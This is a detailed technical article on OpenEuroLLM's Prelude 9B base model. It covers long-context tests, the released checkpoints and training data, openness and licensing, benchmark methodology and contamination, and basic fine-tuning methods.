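The most direct evidence comes from *oellm-9b-256k-sft*, a version of the early 256k model that the Hugging Face user birgermoell trained to follow instructions. This extra training used sequences of only 4,096 tokens, and birgermoell then ran a needle-in-a-haystack test, mainly to find out whether the model could still retrieve information from much longer texts. In this test, a long, repetitive filler text contains a single sentence with a passphrase, such as "sunrise-wren-raven", and a question at the end asks for it. The test covered eight lengths, from 512 to about 262,000 tokens, with the passphrase at the beginning, at the end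 and at three points in between.

The model found the passphrase in all 40 cases. It was worse at following the instruction to answer with nothing else. It gave only the passphrase in all five cases at 512 tokens but in none at 128,000 or 262,000, where it typically put the passphrase in a sentence.

A harder version used random codes of letters and digits, which the tokenizer breaks into many small pieces. The model returned only 11 of 25 codes correctly in texts of 512 to 8,000 tokens but, for no obvious reason, all 15 at the three longest lengths. One failure came at 8,000 tokens with the code right next to the question, so distance can't have caused it. In another, the model copied the record number from the question instead of the code. birgermoell concludes that the model has trouble copying such codes and telling them apart, rather than reaching distant text.

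The test had only five cases for each length and type, so a model that succeeded 55% of the time would still get all five right about once in twenty attempts. The filler was also repetitive, so the one unusual sentence stood out more than a clause in a long contract would. The tested model is a fine-tuned descendant of a pre-release version, so the released model may do better or worse. birgermoell points out in *oellm-9b-256k-simpo* that the result doesn't automatically carry over even to the next stage of the same experiment, which had not yet been through the test.

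More demanding tests exist. HELMET, one of the tests Ai2 uses to compare models, includes answering questions about long texts and learning a task from many examples. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) introduces ONERULER, which covers 26 languages and may be the most relevant test for a European model. Some of its seven tasks require the model to combine information from the whole text instead of finding a single item. In others the passphrase may be missing, so the model also has to recognise when there is nothing to find.

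## The published checkpoints, logs and data

OpenEuroLLM published enough of Prelude's training record for outsiders to follow how the model changed and to rerun parts of the training. But they could not repeat the whole run when the model came out, because the data for the annealing phase, the last fifth of the run, was not yet public.

### What the release contains

| Item | Contents | What it allows |
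|---|---|---|
| Final model | Parameters, tokenizer, model card | Running, testing and adapting Prelude |
| Pre-anneal and post-anneal versions | The model before and after the annealing phase | Measuring what annealing changed, or annealing again on other data |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the model from earlier in the run | Finding out when an ability or an error appeared |
| Configuration and code | The settings of the run and the software behind it | Rerunning training steps or starting a similar run |
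| Logs | Loss, speed and other measurements | Finding unusual moments in the run |
| Data | Sources, tokens per language, software for preparing the text | Checking what the model learned from |
| Scores | Test results and the testing software | Checking the results and testing other models the same way |

The pre-anneal version may be the most useful for anyone who wants a model that is stronger in one language. It was saved just before the learning rate began to fall, so a team could run its own annealing phase on mostly Norwegian text, for example. Starting from the finished model would mean raising the learning rate again, which usually undoes some of what annealing gained. OpenEuroLLM doesn't explain in its announcement how the final model differs from the post-anneal version, but the difference is probably the extension of the context window to 256k tokens.

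The training text is harder to obtain than the other items. The main phase used about 8 trillion tokens, or some 32 terabytes at four bytes each. The announcement links to repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site that doesn't host files on that scale. The only data the project's standing page mentions on GitHub is the breakdown by source and language. Users presumably have to download the text from the original datasets and prepare it with the consortium's software.

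*Initial Training Data Catalogue* (Oepen, Bañón and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared library of existing text collections, with documentation and statistics for each. OpenEuroLLM reported in March 2026 that it keeps read-only copies of these datasets on the public European supercomputers LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum. Researchers with access to these machines may not need to download the data.

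### From a checkpoint's name to its token count

The consortium publishes each intermediate checkpoint as a branch, a separate version of the model's repository on Hugging Face, and names it after the training step. The branch iter_0124800 holds the model as it was after step 124,800. Every step used 8,388,608 tokens, so the token count follows from the name:

tokens = step × 8,388,608

The checkpoint iter_0124800 was trained on 124,800 × 8,388,608 tokens, or about 1.05 trillion. To find the checkpoint closest to 3 trillion tokens, a researcher can divide 3 trillion by 8,388,608, which gives about 357,628, and round to the nearest multiple of 2,400, which is iter_0357600.

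With one save every 2,400 steps, the planned run of 1,192,093 steps produces 496 regular checkpoints, or 497 with the final state. Of the regular checkpoints, 397 come from before the annealing phase and 99 from during it. At 18.2 gigabytes each, the full set would take up about 9 terabytes. These numbers are upper limits. OpenEuroLLM does not give the number of public checkpoints in the announcement or in the July model card, which refers readers to the repository's list of branches.

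Each branch also contains a small file with the checkpoint's 144 sample completions. Besides the French capital and the fairy tale, they cover the opposite of "hot" and the temperature at which water boils. The software used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so differences between two checkpoints' completions come from their parameters and not from chance. A Norwegian speaker could read these files from fifty branches in an afternoon without downloading the model.

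The completions give only a first impression, because there is one sentence per topic and language. Greedy decoding also hides how close the probabilities were. A model that gives the wrong answer a probability of 51% and the right one 49% produces the same text as one that gives the wrong answer nearly 100%.

According to the card, a branch holds the parameters, the configuration and the tokenizer. The card doesn't mention the optimizer state (Adam's running averages of earlier gradients), which is needed to continue the run exactly. The practical loss is small, because old gradients fade from these averages quickly. After 100 steps, only 0.6% of the old average of squared gradients remains. A team that restarts training with a short warmup should soon be close to the original course.

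### Dating a rule of Norwegian grammar

A researcher might want to know when Prelude learned that Norwegian adjectives agree with their nouns. "The house is big" is *huset er stort*, but "the car is big" is *bilen er stor*, because "house" is neuter and "car" is not. English adjectives never change this way, so a model can't learn the rule from English text.

The usual tool is the minimal pair, similar to the sentence pairs in Kunz's grammar test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) describes a minimal pair as two sentences that differ in exactly one element. The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence. It doesn't have to write anything or follow an instruction, so the method suits a base model, even early in training.

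MultiBLiMP, one of the consortium's tests for Prelude, has minimal pairs in 101 languages, but only for subject-verb agreement. Norwegian verbs have the same form for every subject, so a researcher testing Norwegian has to write new pairs.

At an early checkpoint, the model might give *stor* a probability of 0.010 after *huset er* and *stort* 0.004, so it fails. At a later checkpoint, the probabilities might be 0.002 and 0.020, so it passes. The probabilities are low because many other words could follow, but only which of the two is higher matters. Half the pairs should use nouns like *bil*, which take *stor*. Otherwise a model that always gave *stort* the higher probability would get a perfect score.

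With 200 such pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 43% and 57%. If the score is near 50% at the start of the run and above 90% at the end, the researcher can test the checkpoint in the middle, then the middle of whichever half contains the rise, and so on. About nine tests narrow the rise to two neighbouring checkpoints and require 164 gigabytes of downloads instead of 9 terabytes. This method assumes that the score rises once and stays up, so testing a few more checkpoints on either side is worthwhile.

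The model trained on 20 billion tokens between neighbouring checkpoints, and about 115 million of those were Norwegian if the language had an equal share of the non-English text.

The same procedure works for a factual error. The correct completion of *Norges lengste elv er* ("Norway's longest river is") is Glomma. The researcher can compare the probabilities of Glomma and Tana, another Norwegian river, at each checkpoint and look for the point where Tana becomes more likely.

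One sentence is a weak test of whether a model knows a fact, however. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested whether a model becomes able to use a fact in every kind of task at the same point in training. It followed facts through 105 checkpoints of one model, 100 of them from the main stage of pre-training, and repeated the analysis on 102 checkpoints of Ai2's Olmo 3.1 32B. It concludes that what a model knows depends on the task. The researcher should therefore also ask about the river in other ways, for example with a multiple-choice question.

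### Why a date is not a cause

If Tana becomes more probable than Glomma between two checkpoints, it is hard to attribute the change to particular text in that interval, such as a batch of pages about salmon fishing in the Tana. The model also processed 20 billion tokens of other text in the same interval, all of which changed the same parameters. Earlier text may have brought the two names almost level, so that any small change would have been enough to reverse their order. For the grammar rule, the cause could even be text in another language, since Danish and Swedish adjectives follow the same rule.

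An error that seems to appear during annealing may also be due to chance. When two answers are almost equally likely, the model can switch between them from one checkpoint to the next while the learning rate is high, then settle on the wrong one during annealing.

GeekRadar says that, in general, establishing a cause would take controlled experiments. Prelude's files allow such an experiment for the main phase. A team could restart from the checkpoint before the change and train for 2,400 steps twice, once on the original text and once without the pages about the Tana. If the error appears only in the run with those pages, they are probably the cause, and repeating both runs would help rule out chance. Based on the estimates for the full run, each rerun would take about 1,500 to 2,400 GPU-hours, which a university group could get from a public supercomputer.

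In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model can use in Persian what it learned in English. Checkpoints alone can't show this, because the model may have learned a fact from Persian text. The researchers therefore removed particular facts from Persian text and used it to continue training a model that had been trained on English. They tested the model on 500 facts, some about famous subjects and some related to Persian culture.

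Very few facts carried over from English to Persian. Under the strictest removal, the model failed to produce a large majority of the facts in Persian, although it knew them in English. Facts related to Persian culture, which are much rarer in English text, hardly transferred at all. This weakens the case for giving English so much of Prelude's training text, at least for facts. But Prelude's training mixed languages from the start, which may help transfer more than adding one language later.

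### Studies of other models' checkpoints

Most research of this kind has used English models. *Beetle* (2026), which introduces a set of bilingual models, notes that very few models come with checkpoints for any other language. Some recent studies of those few models indicate what Prelude's files could add.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) used eight checkpoints of BLOOM-1b7, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, from step 1,000 to step 300,000. The researchers identified the parts of the network that make verbs agree with their subjects and compared them across languages. The overlap grew during training. For some pairs of languages it rose sharply and then levelled off, while for others it grew gradually. Eight checkpoints were too few to date the sharp rises precisely.

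The earliest checkpoints matter most, because models learn the basics early in training. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) tested whether a model represents a word and its translations in the same way internally. It took the internal vectors for a concept from text in some languages, inserted them while the model was processing another language, and checked whether the model still produced the right word. In Apertus, a Swiss model whose training data includes 1,811 languages, this already worked at the first public checkpoint and improved little afterwards. That checkpoint came after 210 billion tokens, so these shared representations had probably formed earlier. EuroLLM's first checkpoint came after about 48 billion tokens, and that of OLMo 2, an English model from Ai2, after about 1 billion.

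*Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) ran into the same limit with seven Apertus checkpoints. The pattern under study was already present in the first checkpoint, so the researchers turned to Pythia, an older English model with checkpoints from almost the beginning of training.

Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, avoided the problem by training their own 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and saving it much more often. They found that the model at first translated words mostly by copying and by relying on words that look alike, and only later developed more general ways of translating.

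Prelude's first regular checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens. That is too late to observe the model starting to learn English, but a language with an even share had supplied only about 115 million tokens by then. Researchers may still be able to observe the model learning the smaller languages, if the consortium has published the early branches.

### How open is "fully open"?

OpenEuroLLM calls the release "fully open, end to end" in its announcement, but says in a footnote that the annealing data will be published later. Until then, outsiders can rerun only the first four fifths of the training run.

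Even with all the data, a second run would produce a model with a similar loss and similar scores, but not an identical one. Graphics processors round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order can vary between runs, and the tiny differences grow over a million steps. An outsider could already check the record on a small scale by training from one checkpoint to the next on the published text and comparing the loss with the logs.

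In early December 2026, the Prelude release was incomplete by two standards of openness. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) uses "fully open" for models whose training data, code and weights are all public. OpenEuroLLM promises on its home page that its models will be "truly open", including data, documentation, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics.

The best-known definition of open-source AI is less strict about data. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published it in October 2024. It requires developers to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They must describe all the data and say where to get any that is publicly available, but they don't have to release the data itself.

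The initiative's reason is that some data, such as medical records, can't lawfully be made public, and a stricter rule would exclude any model trained on it. Critics reply that nobody can fully study or rebuild a model from a description of its data. Prelude's main phase seems to meet the definition easily. The announcement doesn't describe the text used in the annealing phase, so it isn't enough for that phase to meet the definition. According to Cornelißen, the data summary that EU law requires accompanies the final model card, but such summaries are usually too general to rebuild a dataset from. A full description of the annealing mix would be enough to meet the definition, even before the text itself is public.

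The European Open Source AI Index, run by language researchers in the Netherlands, rates how open models are on separate criteria instead of giving a yes or no. Its version of 27 August 2026, which predates Prelude's release, lists Apertus second, Ai2's Olmo fourth and EuroLLM 14th. Alibaba's Qwen, the family whose layout Prelude follows, is sixth from the bottom.

Prelude should score well on the index's criteria for base model weights, training code, model card and licence. The base model's data would probably earn only partial credit for now. The index also covers the data and weights of the version meant for end users, which the consortium had not yet released. It also covers a preprint and a published paper, and the announcement links to neither. The consortium could close most of these gaps by releasing the annealing data, the post-trained model and a technical report.

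### Apache 2.0 and the rights in the text

The consortium licenses the whole release, including the training data, under Apache 2.0, but a licence can only grant rights that the licensor holds. The consortium can license its parameters, code, logs and documentation. A newspaper article that a crawler copied into HPLT 3.0 still belongs to the newspaper or its author, so a user can't rely on the Apache licence to republish it.

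The makers of the source datasets are in the same position. HPLT, for example, licenses only the packaging of its data and says it doesn't own the text. MultiSynt/MT carries a CC0 waiver, but the translators can waive only their own rights, and a translation of a copyrighted text normally needs the author's permission too.

Since 2019, European copyright law has given developers some room to copy text for training, through exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. Research organisations may copy works they have lawful access to for scientific research. Anyone else may copy such works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights, for example in a file that disallows crawlers. The exceptions don't include a general right to share the copied text, so publishing training data is legally riskier than training on it.

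More owners are now objecting. *Common Corpus* (2025) cites a finding that 5% of all tokens in C4, a widely used web collection, were restricted within one year, with a disproportionate share coming from the best-maintained and most important sources. The Apertus developers responded by honoring such objections in older crawls as well.

Prelude's release is Apache-licensed, but its listed training sources include DCLM, which the consortium classed as non-permissive in its March 2026 report. An alternative is to use only text whose owners allow it, as in MixtureVitae, the permissive dataset that the consortium helped to build but didn't list among Prelude's sources.

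OpenEuroLLM probably left MixtureVitae out because it is too small. It has a few hundred billion tokens, less than a twentieth of what was needed to train Prelude. *Common Corpus* lists other openly licensed collections, including Open License Corpus with 228 billion tokens, Common Pile with 1 trillion, and KL3M with 1.2 trillion, mostly from US government sources. Together, these would fall well short of 10 trillion tokens, and they are in English. Repeating the text several times would help with the shortfall but would not add any Latvian or Maltese text.

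The release still makes legal checks easier for companies because they can see which collections the consortium used, though they have to judge the rights themselves. Cornelißen considers the release a real advantage for firms that have to examine where a model's data came from.

### Olmo 3, Apertus, Marin and Olmicro

Several other developers publish their training data and code as well as their models. Ai2 made Olmo 3 and Olmicro, a set of small models it released on 30 November 2026, days before Prelude. The Marin project's latest model, Snowball, is a mixture of experts that uses about 2 billion of its 67 billion parameters for each token.

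| Release | Parameters | Training data | Checkpoints | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude 9B | 9 billion | Public except for the annealing phase | One save every 2,400 steps, number of public ones not announced | Promised |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Public | From step 0, across three stages | Yes |
| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | Public | From 210 billion tokens | Yes |
| Marin Snowball | 67 billion | Public | Over 100 post-trained variants on record | Yes |
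| Olmicro | 0.275 to 2.7 billion | Public | 1,707, across three stages | No |

Olmo 3 is the most complete of these. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post from the team behind the model, lists full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints, logs and a detailed technical report. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 21 checkpoints from the main training stage alone, starting with the untrained network at step 0. Ai2 also publishes the model's post-training data and intermediate stages, so researchers can trace a behavior of the finished assistant back to the stage that produced it, whereas Prelude has no post-training stages yet.

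Olmicro is a better choice than Prelude for studying how model size affects learning. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models with the same design and training recipe, mostly with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The smallest takes about a day to train on a single server with eight GPUs, so a university group can repeat the entire run with one change, which it could not do with Prelude. According to *Olmicro* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, the files include the optimizer state, so a restarted run can continue exactly where it left off. Like Prelude at its release, Olmicro has no post-trained models.

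Marin's strength is its record of decisions. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that all the information needed to reproduce Snowball is public on GitHub and Discord, a chat service. The team tracked more than 100 post-trained variants with their data, code and design decisions, and the released version descends from a tree of 14 models. Such a record includes failed attempts, which reports often omit, but chat messages are harder to search and cite.

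Marin also has a public register of its source datasets, which Held calls permissively licensed. As with Prelude, the term probably refers to the licences on the datasets, not to the rights in every page, because the known collections of openly licensed text are far smaller than Marin's 25 trillion tokens.

Apertus is the closest match to Prelude in size and languages. Its developers released all their data and a chat version, and have since followed it with *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which also handles media other than text. But Prelude could be the better source for research on how a model learns several languages, because its checkpoints are evenly spaced and begin after 20 billion tokens, compared with 210 billion for Apertus.

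## Benchmark results

In OpenEuroLLM's own tests, Prelude is among the strongest open models of its size on multilingual tasks and roughly level with other fully open models in English. In German it leads the fully open models but trails Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B. Most of these tests only require the model to pick the right answer from a list, so the results measure its knowledge and comprehension more than its writing.

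### Testing a model that only continues text

A base model may respond to a question with more questions, so testers usually give it several possible answers and check which one it assigns the highest probability, rather than asking it to write its own.

Suppose a test passage reads "The ferry leaves Helsinki at nine in the morning and reaches Tallinn two hours later." The question is when the ferry arrives, and the options are A (nine), B (ten), C (eleven) and D (noon). The software puts all of this into one text, adds "Answer:" and checks what probability the model gives each letter as the next token. The probabilities might be 0.12 for A, 0.22 for B, 0.41 for C and 0.15 for D. The remaining 0.10 is spread over other tokens, which the software ignores. C is the most probable option and is correct, so the model gets a point. It would also get one point if C had 0.23 and B 0.22, because the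 size of the lead doesn't affect the score.

This format only works if the model has learned that a letter stands for the option printed next to it. Small models often haven't, which probably explains why one of the project's reference models scored no better than guessing on MMLU. The alternative is the cloze format, which leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities of the answers themselves, here "nine", "ten", "eleven" and "noon" after "The ferry arrives at". The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi used this format as a baseline in a competition on testing models early in training. TII's *neurips 2025 e2lmc early stage evaluation for llm training competition* reports that a cloze version of MMLU showed informative progress where the standard version failed. The organisers took this as a sign that the problem was the question format rather than a lack of knowledge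 in the models.

In the cloze format, long answers tend to score lower than short ones because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of four tokens with a probability of 0.3 each gets 0.3⁴, or 0.0081. An answer of eight tokens with 0.5 each gets only 0.0039, although each of its tokens was more likely. Testers therefore often divide the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length. They usually measure length in characters, because different models' tokenizers can split the same answer into different numbers of tokens.

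Testers also often put a few solved examples before the question, which is called few-shot testing. The examples don't change the model's parameters, but they show what kind of continuation should follow. For its small models of August 2025, OpenEuroLLM used no examples on four tests, five examples on MMLU and ten on each of the other six.

All these choices affect the score, so scores from different laboratories are rarely comparable. OpenEuroLLM has published its testing software, which lets others test new models in the same way.

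### Correcting for lucky guesses

A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its score will be about

score = k + 0.25 × (1 − k)

Solving for k gives the usual correction for chance:

k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

A score of 55% then corresponds to answering 40% of the questions without guessing. The correction can also change how large a difference looks. Scores of 70% and 40% become 60% and 20%, which raises the ratio between them from 1.75 to 3. The corrected values are only rough, because a model can often rule out one or two options and guess among the rest.

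With two options, the formula becomes (score − 0.5) / 0.5, so a score of 90% drops to 80%. Correcting for chance matters for averages over several tests, because a model that guessed on everything would average 37.5% over one four-option test and one two-option test. OpenEuroLLM doesn't say in its announcement whether it corrects its averages for chance.

### Five multilingual tests

OpenEuroLLM names five multilingual tests in the announcement and adds that there are more.

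| Test | Task | Score from guessing | Origin of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | Answer a question about a short passage | 25% | English, translated by people |
| Global MMLU | Answer school, university and professional exam questions | 25% | English, translated partly by machine |
| INCLUDE | Answer questions from local exams | 25% | Written in each language |
| MultiBLiMP | Tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one | 50% | Built from sentences in each language |
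| xHellaSwag | Choose the most sensible continuation of a short text | 25% | English, translated |

The passages in Belebele come from FLORES-200, a collection of translated sentences. Belebele covers 122 language variants, according to *TildeOpen 30b*, the model card of a language model from the Latvian company Tilde. Each variant has the same 900 questions. The answer to each question is in its passage, so the test requires little outside knowledge.

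Global MMLU, in contrast, tests recall. It is a translation of MMLU, which Fraunhofer IAIS's *Teuken Model Card and multilingual benchmarks* describes as covering over 50 subjects, from the humanities to the sciences, at various academic levels. The original is American, and some of its questions concern American law or history, so a model that answers questions about Poland well can still score badly on the Polish version.

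INCLUDE avoids this problem by using questions that people in each country wrote for their own exams, including professional and licensing exams. But the questions differ between languages, so if a model gets 60% in Greek and 50% in Hungarian, the Hungarian exams may have been harder. Writing separate tests is also slow and expensive, and *Towards Cross-Lingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) warns that it often leaves results in different languages with no common basis for comparison.

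MultiBLiMP covers only subject-verb agreement. A German sentence pair might be *Die Hunde bellen* ("The dogs bark") and the ungrammatical *Die Hunde bellt*, which uses the singular verb. Passing does not require knowledge of what the words mean.

In the original HellaSwag, a language model wrote the wrong endings, and the test's developers kept those that other models could not reliably distinguish from the real ending. Translation can weaken such a test, because a model may assign a clumsily translated real ending a lower probability than a wrong one.

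Three of the five tests are translations from English, which can favour models trained on translated text, such as Prelude. The other two, INCLUDE and MultiBLiMP, better show whether its multilingual results depend on that advantage.

### Prelude and its competitors

OpenEuroLLM publishes the scores in a dashboard and a dataset, and its announcement summarises them in words. On the multilingual tests, Prelude "ranks consistently among the strongest of the open models evaluated". On English tests, after decontamination, it is "broadly competitive with other fully open models at similar scale".

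The English claim is weaker. "Broadly competitive" suggests that Prelude loses to some of these models on some tests, and the comparison covers only fully open models, which excludes Qwen. The result is modest for a model trained mostly on English, mathematics and code, but it is less surprising because Ai2 designed Olmo 3, one of its competitors, mainly for English.

For German, Cornelißen examined the charts in the final model card and described the order of the models, without giving figures.

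| Model | Developer | Training data | Average on German tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | Alibaba | Private | Noticeably higher than Prelude |
| EuroLLM 1.5 9B | EuroLLM project | Public | Lower than Prelude |
| Apertus 8B | Swiss AI Initiative | Public | Lower than Prelude |
| Olmo 3 7B | Ai2 | Public | Lower than Prelude |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | Private | Lower than Prelude |

Prelude's lead over the other fully open models is the most useful of these results for a developer who needs to know what data a model was trained on. The lead over Llama 3.1 8B means less, because Meta released that model in July 2024, more than two years before Prelude. Without figures, readers also can't tell whether Prelude leads by one point or ten. A score of 70% on a test with 900 questions has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so a narrow lead on one test could be due to chance, while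 an average over many tests is more reliable.

Qwen3.5 9B doesn't beat Prelude on every German test; Cornelißen says Prelude does as well or better on CoQA. Originally an English test, CoQA consists of conversations about short texts, in which a question such as "Who found the dog?" might be followed by just "Where?" The model writes its answer, and the software measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "behind the school" and the model writes "behind the old school", three of the model's four words match and no reference words are missing, so the answer scores 0.86 out of 1.

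Prelude and Qwen3.5 9B have about the same average in the multilingual comparison, according to Cornelißen. Qwen is clearly better in German, but Prelude could make up the difference in other languages. For example, if Qwen led by 5 points in ten languages, Prelude would need to lead by only 2 points in the other 25 to match its average. Such a pattern would fit the consortium's decision to train its own tokenizer and use so much translated text for smaller languages.

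However, the German suite contains different tests from the multilingual one, so Qwen's lead in German may come from the type of task rather than the language. Comparing the models' German scores on Belebele and Global MMLU alone would help to show which. If Prelude matches Qwen on those two tests, the gap comes mainly from the other German tests.

OpenEuroLLM also tested Norwegian and Finnish in depth but doesn't summarise those results in its announcement. The choice of languages probably reflects the consortium's membership, which includes the universities of Oslo, Helsinki and Turku and several German institutions. The Norwegian results should be particularly informative if the suite uses NorEval, on which Idahl and colleagues' models trained on translated text did worse than those trained on native text. The results could then show whether Prelude's mix of translated and native text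 avoids that weakness.

### Do small languages share in the average?

A model can have a good average score and still fail in several languages. Suppose one model scores 70% in 30 languages and 35% in five, and another scores 65% in all 35. Both average 65%, but the first model's 35% falls to 13% after correcting for chance, so it is almost useless in those five languages.

Such differences are likely in Prelude because it was trained on little native text in the smallest languages, and for many of them only the weaker translation programs supplied the rest. OpenEuroLLM cautions that performance is strongest in languages with a lot of text and that "fluency should not be mistaken for accuracy". A model may write fluent Maltese but get more facts wrong than in Italian.

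The average may also leave out the languages in which Prelude is weakest, because most tests don't cover all of Prelude's languages. In their original versions, Belebele includes 33 of the 36, INCLUDE 21 and Global MMLU 16. Irish is missing from all three, and Latvian, Icelandic and Maltese are in Belebele but in neither of the exam-based tests. For these four languages, a high multilingual average is almost no evidence of how much the model knows. The three detailed suites don't help either, because they cover German, Norwegian and Finnish, which all have far more native text.

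Belebele and INCLUDE both cover Georgian, and the tokenizer's mistake makes the model harder to test in that language. A Belebele passage with its question and options is around 100 words long, or about 2,300 tokens in Georgian. Adding one solved example before the question would bring the text to about 4,600 tokens, more than the 4,096-token context used for most of Prelude's training. In Italian, the same text would need about 270 tokens.

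Belebele is the best of the five tests for comparing languages because its questions are the same in every language. A user could compare Prelude's scores in Maltese and Italian directly, although a difference of less than about 4 points could easily be chance. A second model's scores would help explain a larger difference. If both models do much worse in Maltese, the test's translation may be part of the cause, while a drop in only one model suggests a problem with that model's training.

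*EuroLLM-22B* reports multilingual HellaSwag scores by language for EuroLLM-9B, Apertus 8B and Olmo 3 7B, three of Prelude's competitors. The paper appeared ten months before Prelude's release, so it has no scores for Prelude, and adding them would require running the model under the same settings.

### Questions the model may have seen before

A test loses its value if the questions and answers were in the training text, because the model may have memorised them. All five multilingual tests were online by the spring of 2025, and Prelude's knowledge cutoff is the end of that year, so web crawls could have picked up copies.

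Decontamination usually starts with a search for long word sequences, such as 13 consecutive words, that appear in both a test question and a training document. Developers can then remove the matching documents before training, or leave the matching questions out of the score afterwards. OpenEuroLLM's phrase "decontaminated English benchmarks" suggests the second method.

For example, suppose 100 of a test's 1,000 questions were in the training text. The model gets 90 of those right and 540 of the other 900, for a total of 63%. Without the leaked questions, its score is 60%. A 3-point difference can change the ranking of models with similar scores.

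Cornelißen reports that the consortium acknowledges it did not explicitly check the German tests for overlap with the training data. In its announcement, OpenEuroLLM describes only the English tests as "decontaminated", so it may not have checked the multilingual, Norwegian and Finnish ones either. The tests on which Prelude does best therefore have less protection against leaked questions.

Checking them would also be harder, because part of Prelude's training text comes from MultiSynt/MT, which still contains translations of the English documents that its makers flagged for overlap with tests. If one of those documents contains an MMLU question, its German translation will probably be worded differently from the question in Global MMLU. A search for identical word sequences would then find nothing, even though the model has seen the question and perhaps the answer. Removing the flagged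 documents made no difference to the makers' own small test models, but larger models memorise more.

Training data can affect MultiBLiMP scores even if it doesn't include the test itself. Many of the test's correct sentences come from news sites and other public text, so they may appear in a web crawl, while the altered versions do not. A model could then give a correct sentence a higher probability because that sentence was in its training data, without having learned the grammatical rule.

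Leaked questions could also raise the scores of Prelude's competitors. Outsiders can search the training data of Apertus and Olmo 3, but not that of Qwen3.5 or Llama 3.1. Only Alibaba could therefore check directly whether leaked questions contribute to Qwen's lead in German.

### Before and after annealing

In the July 2026 model card, OpenEuroLLM described evaluation as "ongoing" and gave no scores. The December announcement links to the versions from before and after annealing but doesn't compare their results.

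Testing both versions would take little compute. Belebele has 29,700 questions across Prelude's 33 covered languages, at roughly 300 tokens each. A single A100 could process them in about half an hour if the prompts include no solved examples.

Scores will probably be higher after annealing, since the loss normally falls with the learning rate. Running MMLU in both formats would be more informative. If annealing raised the score with lettered options much more than the cloze score, the model would mainly have learned how to handle multiple-choice questions. Training text with many exam-style questions can have this effect, as the reference models trained on Nemotron-CC suggest. Similar gains in both formats would be better evidence that the model had learned more about the subjects.

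A tester should also include several checkpoints from shortly before the annealing phase, because a single checkpoint that happened to score low would make the improvement look larger than it was.

### Outside tests and missing tasks

No independent test results for the finished model seem to have appeared in the first days after its release. OpenEuroLLM's page for the model, *Prelude*, presents the score dataset as a way to follow "ongoing evaluation work", so the consortium's own results may still change.

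Many outside testers concentrate on finished assistants. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports that the reasoning version of Qwen3.5 9B scored 32 on the company's Intelligence Index, then the highest score of any model with under 10 billion parameters. That version writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and used more than 200 million tokens on the index. A base model would do badly on such a test even if it had the relevant knowledge, so Prelude's post-trained version will be the first version that can be compared fairly. Fraunhofer IAIS runs a European leaderboard for language models, but it belongs to the OpenEuroLLM consortium, so its results would not be fully independent.

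The five multilingual tests named in the announcement don't cover conversation, translation or long documents. It's reasonable to leave out conversation for a base model, but not translation, because a base model can translate if the prompt contains a few sentence pairs and then a new sentence. Translation would be a useful test for a model meant to serve many languages, and *EuroLLM-22B* includes it among its main results. The best evidence on long documents is still birgermoell's search for hidden passphrases, which used an early version of Prelude.

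Multiple-choice tests are also a poor measure of how well a model writes. For example, Tilde's TildeOpen, a model with over 30 billion parameters built mainly for Nordic and Eastern European languages, did about as well as models of similar size on tests of stored knowledge. But in some smaller languages, human reviewers found up to ten times fewer errors per 100 words in its text than in text from Google's Gemma 2.

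GeekRadar gives an example of what a user might need to test separately. A team working with a Norwegian admissions form has to know whether the model can keep a deadline, an exception and two almost identical institution names correct in the same response. A model could correctly answer a separate multiple-choice question about each and still mix up the two names when it writes the text.

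## Fine-tuning, safety and legal duties

Prelude has had no instruction tuning, alignment training or safety filtering, so OpenEuroLLM advises against using it as a chatbot as it is. Turning it into an assistant takes a tiny fraction of the computing used for pre-training. Under the EU's AI Act, the consortium's two main duties are to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training data. Almost everyone who adapts the model has no duties as a model provider.

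### From base model to assistant

The usual first step is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. The software joins each prompt and its answer into a single text, with special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Training then works as in pre-training, except that developers usually count only the model's errors in predicting the answer. After enough examples, the model answers a question and then produces a token that ends its turn.

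Fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it has already learned. Rijo (2026), in *Supervised fine-tuning*, cites LIMA, a project that needed only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, but notes that models trained this way imitate more than they generalise. LIMA started from a 65-billion-parameter model, which held far more knowledge than a model of Prelude's size.

Preference training comes next. Each example has one prompt and two answers, one marked as better. A simple method is SimPO, which lowers this loss:

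L = −ln σ(β × (a − b) − γ)

Here a is the average log-probability per token that the model gives the better answer, and b is the same for the worse one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses β and γ. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the loss is 1.04 when a = −0.8 and b = −1.0. If training moves a to −0.6 and b to −1.4, the loss falls to 0.44. Besides learning which answers to imitate, the model learns which to avoid, such as one that is correct but ignores the requested format.

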